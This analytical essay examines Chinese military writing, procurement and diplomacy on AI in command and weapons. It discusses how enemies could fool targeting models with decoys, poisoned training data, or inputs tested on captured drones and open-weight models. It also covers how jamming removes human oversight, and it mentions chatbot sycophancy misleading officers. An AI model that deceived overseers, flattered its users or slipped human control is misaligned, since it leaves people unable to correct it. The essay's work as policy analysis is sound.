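Other writers usually propose more software to counter deception. Zhang and Meng expect algorithms to assess the reliability and timeliness of information automatically, by looking for related features, unusual deviations and meaning, and to remove what doesn't fit, a process they call noise reduction. This should work well against stale reports and random errors, but it can do harm against a careful deceiver. If nine planted reports place a brigade in the north and one true report places it in the south, the filter could remove the true report because it is the unusual one. Zhang and Meng also want the system to correct its conclusions when new facts contradict them, which helps only if the filter doesn't remove those facts.

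*管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* (a glimpse of the inner workings of intelligentized battle management) is the most direct attempt to deal with deception and jamming together. In this *PLA Daily* essay of 8 December, Zhang Long 张龙, Zhu Lianhong 朱连宏 and Chen Xin 陈鑫 (2026) propose that machines bid for tasks instead of waiting for a central post to assign them. Each machine compares its own condition, the resources it would use to move and its risk of destruction, and the most suitable one claims the target. If the enemy destroys it, another takes its place.

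They recognise that scattered machines with incomplete information, facing an enemy who deceives and jams them, will tend to produce conflicting assessments of the situation. They propose that engineers load every machine before the battle with the same tactical knowledge, including the rules of engagement, joint plans and features of targets, in the form of common reasoning and model weights. Each machine could then work from its own fragments of data and still reach much the same conclusion without contacting the others. The machines would also use cameras and infrared sensors to track the movement and condition of those nearby.

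This approach addresses jamming because it replaces a radio link with preparation and observation. It does not solve the problem of deception, because identical machines can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

Suppose a decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling any one model. If ten drones carry ten independently trained models, about three of them will be fooled on average, and the chance of all ten failing is about six in a million. If they carry copies of one model and see the decoy from similar angles, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that all ten will be fooled and a 70 per cent chance that none will. The average is the same, but when the drones share a model, an enemy can try several decoys on a captured drone, keep the one that works, and expect it to work on the other nine.

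Drones that watch their neighbours could spread the error further. If one drone turns towards a decoy, the others may take the turn as evidence that the target is real. An enemy might also fly a drone that looks and moves like a member of the group. The designers could reduce these risks by mixing several models in each group, but then the drones' decisions would conflict more often when they could not communicate, which the essay set out to prevent.

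### When a human check is worth the delay

Whether a person should review a machine's decision depends on numbers that these essays leave out. A simple rule, which does not come from any Chinese source, brings the two sides of the argument together. Review pays when

(chance of deception) × (chance that the person catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the delay.

In a slow case, a rocket unit's software finds what looks like an enemy headquarters but has a 20 per cent chance of being a decoy. An officer who spent ten minutes comparing it with other pictures would recognise half of such decoys. Firing at a decoy would waste the rockets and reveal the launchers, a loss of 100 points on a common scale, so the expected gain from review is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 points. A real headquarters has a 5 per cent chance of moving away in those ten minutes, and missing it would be a loss of 75 points.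 The delay matters only if the headquarters is real, so the expected loss from review is 0.8 × 0.05 × 75 = 3 points. The officer should therefore review the target, and with the other numbers unchanged, review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a decoy was above about 7 per cent.

The officer can also look for too long. If the chance of the headquarters leaving grows by half a percentage point a minute, and longer study catches more decoys but with diminishing returns, the result might be:

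| Time spent on review | Chance of catching a decoy | Expected gain | Expected cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 minutes | 35% | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 12 | 9 | 3 |

In a fast case, a ship's radar shows a missile 27 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres a second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. Each attempt to shoot it down takes ten seconds and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Three attempts leave a 2.7 per cent chance that the missile gets through. If the crew spend ten seconds on review, they have time for only two attempts, and the chance rises to 9 per cent. If the missile is real and the ship is worth 1,000 points, the delay increases the expected loss by 63 points.

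Suppose the radar echo has a 30 per cent chance of being false, a person could recognise one false echo in ten, and firing at a false echo wastes interceptors worth 20 points. Human review then gains an average of 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6 points and loses 0.7 × 63, or about 44. Even a person who recognised every false echo would gain only 6 points. The tempo argument therefore holds for this ship, although the enemy is deceiving the ship more often than it deceived the rocket unit.

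Whether human review is worthwhile also depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose the same ship is near a busy air route in peacetime, where 95 out of 100 such alarms are airliners and the crew could recognise half of them in ten seconds. The expected loss from the delay is now 0.05 × 63, or about 3 points. Review is therefore worthwhile if shooting down an airliner counts as a loss of more than about 7 points, and any reasonable scale would put it far higher. A navy that sets its guns to automatic for war therefore needs a reliable way to switch them back to human review.

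The rule depends on accurate estimates, and the chance of deception is the hardest to estimate because an army doesn't record the deceptions it fails to notice. A person may also be less likely to catch a deception than commanders think, for instance if the officer spends the review time consulting the kind of flattering chatbot that Liu described. The rule also leaves out the good strikes that a reviewer wrongly stops, which should be counted with the harm from delay.

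The enemy can also make human review a greater disadvantage by using faster missiles and moving potential targets more often, and can make review impossible by jamming.

### People for campaigns, machines at the edge

Several Chinese texts reconcile the need for human checks with the need for speed by dividing authority between people and machines. The clearest example is a 2019 proposal by Yuan Yi and colleagues, in which machines would command air defence and people would decide when to begin a war. This division is broadly sound, because campaign decisions usually allow hours for review and a mistake can be enormous, while air and missile defence allows only seconds and many mistakes waste only an interceptor.

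In a February 2020 article on cyber and electronic warfare, printed beside Li and Zhao's essay, Zhao Guolin 赵国林, Liang Nianfeng 梁念峰 and Zhou Guangtao 周广涛 instead based the degree of autonomy on an attack's effect. They wanted machines to learn and reason for themselves in "soft attack", while decisions on "hard destruction" would build on interaction between people and machines. The distinction makes sense for jamming, which can be switched off if it is a mistake, unlike a missile strike. It fits less well for soft attacks that are hard to reverse, such as corrupting the computers of a power station that supplies a hospital.

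In more recent essays, the boundary can move. *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (getting combat power from flexible command), an October 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, keeps centralised command as a precondition and adds "dynamic authorisation" and ways to recover from damage. In the scheme described by Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin, the commander states a general intention, and software divides it into tasks with fixed limits, such as areas of movement and periods of radio silence. Units may change their methods within those limits. The system makes other units adjust only when a local problem passes a set threshold and could affect the whole task.

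A threshold of this kind responds only to difficulties that the machine detects. A drone under heavy fire would trigger it, but one attacking rubber decoy guns would report no problem.

Lim found that *PLA Daily* also describes autonomy as a limited delegation in which commanders keep the authority to intervene. Jamming takes away the means to use that authority, so a system designed with a person on the loop operates without one for as long as the jamming lasts. Planners who promise human intervention therefore have to decide in advance what the machine may do when nobody can intervene.

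The level of command also indicates only roughly how much time a decision allows and how much is at stake. Choosing a supply route is part of campaign planning but may matter little, while one shot by an air-defence battery can bring down an airliner. Yuan's group allowed for this by excluding politically sensitive operations from machine command. But someone still has to recognise that an operation has become sensitive, and in air defence they may have only seconds to do so.

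Errors at the edge also affect decisions at higher levels. Suppose a campaign commander believes the enemy has 30 guns. Machines attack ten targets and report ten guns destroyed, but seven were decoys. Even with full authority, no jamming and all night to decide, the commander could still plan against 20 guns when there are 27. Dividing authority by level protects the commander's decision only if someone has checked the reports behind it. That check can be slower than the strikes. For example, staff could review a sample of the strike pictures that evening.

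NBR also argues that the risk of escalation will probably increase if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because outsiders won't understand how it reaches decisions or which data it uses. A foreign government whose ship came under fire from an automated battery would have to guess whether Beijing had ordered the attack. Even a small engagement could then lead to a very large loss, which strengthens the case for a human check near a disputed border, though the case is weaker once both sides know they are at war.

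Limits that people set before a mission avoid some of these difficulties, because there is usually time to think before launch. A commander can restrict a drone to one valley, to vehicles with guns and to the next 40 minutes. These limits do not help the drone recognise a decoy, but they reduce the harm it can do if it is deceived. Some are easier for an enemy to defeat than others. A drone that relies on satellite navigation can leave the valley without detecting the error if an enemy sends it false signals, and a recognition model can mistake a bus for a gun carrier. The time limit needs only a clock inside the drone, which is much harder for an enemy to interfere with.

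## What purchases, fielded systems and official statements show

An army that wants a drone to stop after a set time, or to obey an operator who overrules it, has to ask someone to build those features, and the PLA publishes some of its requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that PLA organisations issued to companies in 2023 and 2024. The paper concentrates on command, communications, surveillance and targeting. None of the requests it quotes specifies a human override or a model that can withstand adversarial examples or poisoned training data.

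### Software that watches and recommends

The PLA wanted decision support for several levels of command. Some requests were for systems to follow major events in China and abroad, predict how they would develop and help commanders plan a response. These requests often called for "deep web crawling and big data mining" to collect public information. At the tactical level, one request was for software to match intelligence from several sources by target location, and another was for a system to control more than 80 airborne machines at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests covered finding, identifying and tracking a target, and a few covered assessing the damage after a strike.

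*PLA Daily* usually presents AI as an adviser, and these requests fit that picture. The requested systems would also have the kinds of weaknesses that Chinese authors recommend exploiting in an enemy's systems. Anyone, including an enemy, can publish text for a web crawler to find. The algorithm that one request specified for judging damage from drone pictures might make the same mistake that Blue Force made at Zhurihe.

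The clearest request for a machine to act by itself was for network security software that would collect data on network activity and take defensive action when it discovered a vulnerability. Yuan Yi and colleagues had named network defence as a task for machines in 2019, so this request matches the theory. But Probasco and colleagues left most robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study, so their evidence is of little use for judging how much independence the PLA wants in its weapons.

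### Requests that anticipate an opponent

Some buyers did plan for deception. One request for face recognition specified "anti-spoofing features", and another a "liveness" check, which tests whether the camera sees a living person or a photograph. Both require an AI system to resist an attack on its input, so someone in the PLA knows how to write such a requirement. But they concern cameras and visitor terminals, where a guard can check a suspicious face in person, and no one can make that kind of check for a missile.

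Other requests covered algorithms to counteract jamming, systems to prevent intrusions, and tools to detect cyber backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer rather than hidden faults in a trained model. One buyer wanted software to recognise camouflaged people. Others wanted to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter such as waves and rocks, which is easier than rejecting decoys because decoys are designed to resemble targets.

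The most demanding request of this kind was for four models to detect deepfakes (synthetic pictures and videos of people) and three sets of test data. Using several models can help if they make different mistakes. If each of the four misses 20 per cent of fakes and their errors are independent, only 0.16 per cent of fakes will get past all four. But if each also wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos, about 19 per cent of genuine videos will be flagged by at least one model and need further review.

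The PLA was also buying the means to make deepfakes. One request described a "fake sample library" of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with tools to replace the faces and heads of people in videos. Such a library would give the PLA plenty of material for testing its detectors, but detectors improved this way may still be poor at catching American fakes.

The absence of model robustness and human override from the quoted requests proves little. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by topic, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. They chose quotations to illustrate the range of PLA interests, and others cannot search the original requests because they are no longer online. If 20 of the 9,000 requests specified robustness, a random sample of 60 would have only about a one-in-eight chance of including any of them. The requirement could also be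 in a classified document or in a technical annex that the winning company receives later.

The deadlines are better evidence. Many projects had small budgets and only three to six months to finish, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as experimentation and prototyping. A prototype may reasonably lack protection that the final product will need. But Zeng and Zheng's "zero tolerance" for error would require thorough testing, some three million attempts in the earlier example. A three-month project would have to run more than 33,000 attempts a day, even if it spent all its time on testing.

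### Many small suppliers

An earlier CSET study looked at who won the contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a value added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. If China spends $300 billion a year on its military, that is less than a thousandth of two years' spending. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent. (The study gives 16 per cent, which does not fit its own counts.)

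The PLA can publish several documents about one purchase, and an award may follow a request from before 2023 or one that it never made public. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests therefore does not give the share of requests that led to contracts.

State-owned defence companies such as Norinco still led the list, but 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues consider what this means for American sanctions, but it also matters for poisoning and backdoors, because every supplier with access to training data or code is a possible way in. If a foreign intelligence service had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of penetrating each of the 1,560 suppliers, it would have a 79 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

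The dataset covers a very wide range of goods, so an intruder who penetrated one supplier might find that it makes virtual-reality headsets, which would be of little use to them. A spread of small suppliers also limits the damage from any single penetration.

Using commercial language models creates a different vulnerability. Some of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read called for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. An enemy can download the same model and search for inputs that mislead it, without running any tests against a Chinese unit. Additional training by the PLA would make some of those inputs fail, but probably not all.

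### What displayed systems leave to people

In August 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a planning system of the sort these requests describe. Semafor's summary of that report, *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), says the "intelligent strike planning system" helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources. A Taiwanese summary, Newtalk's *解放軍為協調大規模空襲推出新AI* (2026) (the PLA introduces new AI to coordinate large air raids), adds that the software arranges the waves of an attack and divides the tasks among formations. It also analyses target selection, firepower allocation, the route through enemy defences and the results of the strike, while human commanders make the final decision.

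The scale of the attacks makes that decision harder. According to Sputnik Brasil's *Exército chinês emprega IA que pode coordenar ondas de ataque* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, the system can run exercises with dozens of formations and hundreds of targets. A commander with an hour to approve a plan for 300 targets has 12 seconds for each. If 15 of the 300 are decoys and the commander instead studies a random sample of 30 carefully, the sample has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one decoy, but on average it includes only 1.5 of the 15. Finding one should lead to a wider check, if the aircraft can wait.

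A false report that the first wave destroyed a missile battery could also send the second wave past a battery that still works. None of the three summaries mentions decoys or false data in the exercises.

Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025) describes Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System, which took part in a PLA exercise. The system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, planned strikes, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. A video at Norinco's stand at the Zhuhai air show presented almost all of this as autonomous, except the command to fire. The sales video is weak evidence of how well the system works, but better evidence that Norinco thought its customers wanted a machine to prepare the strike and a person to order it.

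EurAsian Times (2026) reports that in a Chinese drone swarm system demonstrated in March, a single operator could control up to 96 drones. Checking all 96 drones' targets once in ten minutes would leave the operator about six seconds for each. The operator is formally in or on the loop, but in practice can only set the swarm's task and perhaps call it off, not examine what each drone has recognised.

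The PLA also uses AI where an enemy's decoys have little effect. Malay Mail (2026) describes an air force system for aerial refuelling, which technicians first tried in training in late 2025. It monitors the airspace, calculates how much fuel each aircraft has and pairs aircraft for refuelling. Most of its data come from China's own aircraft, so an enemy would have to break into the network or jam it to interfere. A wrong pairing is also easier to notice than a wrong target, because a pilot who is short of fuel will report it.

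A research project on satellite images is the furthest from human supervision. Kong's *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that their system, a language model that directs a set of specialised tools, overcomes obstacles without human intervention. In a port-monitoring experiment described in The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026), a recognition model failed because other work was occupying the processors, and the system diagnosed the problem and switched to another model.

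Switching to a substitute model would be useful against an enemy who tries to saturate China's computers. But if the substitute is easier to fool, the enemy could overload the processors and then deploy decoys. The fault was also easy for the platform to detect because the first model stopped working, whereas a deceived model keeps running.

### Five conditions for an unacceptable weapon

China's most detailed official position on human control concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Governments discuss these in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In a working paper for the group, CCW GGE (2022), China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

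1. It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. It operates without human intervention or control.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads these characteristics as cumulative, so a weapon that lacks even one of them is only subject to regulation. The ban would not cover a drone that selects its own targets, does not respond to its operators, cannot be recalled and attacks every vehicle it detects, if its recognition model stays fixed after launch, because it would lack the fifth characteristic. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, so a ban that applies only to indiscriminate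 weapons would add little.

Jamming makes the third characteristic hard to apply, because a stop command that works on a test range may be useless in battle. A definition that accounts for adversaries would have to state whether the command must work under attack.

The fifth characteristic involves a weakness that an enemy could exploit, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field is open to poisoned data and false rewards. China, however, objects that such a weapon could develop in unexpected ways even if no one attacks it. None of the five characteristics depends on how easily an opponent could deceive the weapon. The paper calls for autonomous weapons to be "secure, reliable, manageable", and a reliable weapon presumably has to resist deception, but these words set no testable standard. Chinese statements to the group instead tie the phrase "always under human control" to compliance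 with humanitarian law.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a different proposal from seven European governments, including France and Germany, to outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That wording does not also require a system to be indiscriminate and capable of learning, so the jammed drone might well fall under it.

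Chinese diplomats reject the criticism that almost no weapons fall into the category they would ban. In interviews for *China's position on autonomous weapons*, delegates said that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. That is possible, but a developer could avoid the ban by adding a stop command.

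The working paper is a proposal for what all states should agree to, and it does not bind the PLA in the meantime. In another working paper, China (2025) called the convention a crucial platform for discussing these weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any of the large military powers can block a rule it opposes.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi Jinping has used similar words about AI in general. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while Donald Trump resisted curbs. The two still agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a deceived battery launched an attack, Beijing could use such a channel to explain that nobody had ordered it.

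They met again in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the talks, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This statement is in writing, but it comes from only one side and covers AI as a whole. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the disagreement that remained.

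The account of a specifically military commitment comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America did not find this agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Its scope is also uncertain. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as applying to major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

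In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise, agreeing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is better documented because both governments included it in their published summaries of the meeting.

None of these formulas gives the deception of military AI as its reason. They would also require hardly any change to the systems China has displayed, because a human is already "involved" in each one. A commander approves the air force's strike plan, a person gives Norinco's command to fire, and an operator launches the 96 drones. To address deception, a promise would have to cover what that person can see, how long they have to look, and whether they can still stop the machine when an enemy jams the link.

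### Weak officers or untrusted machines

Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA buys decision support software to make up for weak officers. If they are right, the purchases make reliance on the software more likely, because leaders who doubt their commanders will want them to follow it, and commanders who know this will seldom overrule it.

The requests are weak evidence for that motive, because they describe what the PLA wants but not why. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use similar software. Suppose an army that trusts its officers has a 90 per cent chance of buying decision-support software, and one that distrusts them has a 95 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought trust and distrust equally likely should be only 51 per cent confident of distrust after learning of the purchase. The argument depends much more on Xi's complaints about his generals and on the purges.

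Lim argues that if Xi is trying to replace commanders' judgement with software, he is imposing this on an institution that has publicly rejected the idea for years. Officers who disagree could resist quietly by running the software for inspections but planning in the old way.

The opposite reading is that central control and doubts about the technology hold autonomy back. Liu reports that *PLA Daily* called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" in June 2026, which suggests such doubts. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) adds that the PLA's top-down command limits how far commanders can adapt to conditions on the ground. That gives the PLA an obvious reason not to allow drones more freedom than its commanders have.

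But FPRI treats central control as a danger when combined with AI, not as a restraint on AI. If the Party censors the intelligence reports used to train planning software, the software may exaggerate China's chances in a war over Taiwan, and a rigid chain of command will be slow to correct the error.

The two readings conflict less if they apply to different kinds of machine. A leader who distrusts officers may like software that recommends the same plan to every headquarters and shows superiors who departed from it, but has reason to dislike a weapon that chooses targets after losing contact. That would explain heavy investment in decision support combined with a human command to fire, which is roughly the pattern in the displayed systems. The pattern doesn't confirm the explanation, since an army that trusted its officers might buy the same things.

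More specific requests could help to distinguish distrust of officers from distrust of machines. If the PLA asked for software that records each time an officer departs from a recommendation and reports it to a higher headquarters, that would suggest distrust of officers. Requests for displays that show a model's uncertainty, keep the original pictures beside its labels, and let an officer reject a target with one key would suggest distrust of machines. Probasco and colleagues quote neither kind of request.

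Even those documents would not show what happens after delivery. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which proposals produced workable products or which products the PLA adopted, and they had no information on performance in tests or operations. Two brigades might buy the same planning system at the same price, but officers in one might check the pictures and reject 30 of every 100 recommendations, while officers in the other approve all 100 because their colonel is in a hurry. Only the brigades' own logs would record this difference, not the contracts.
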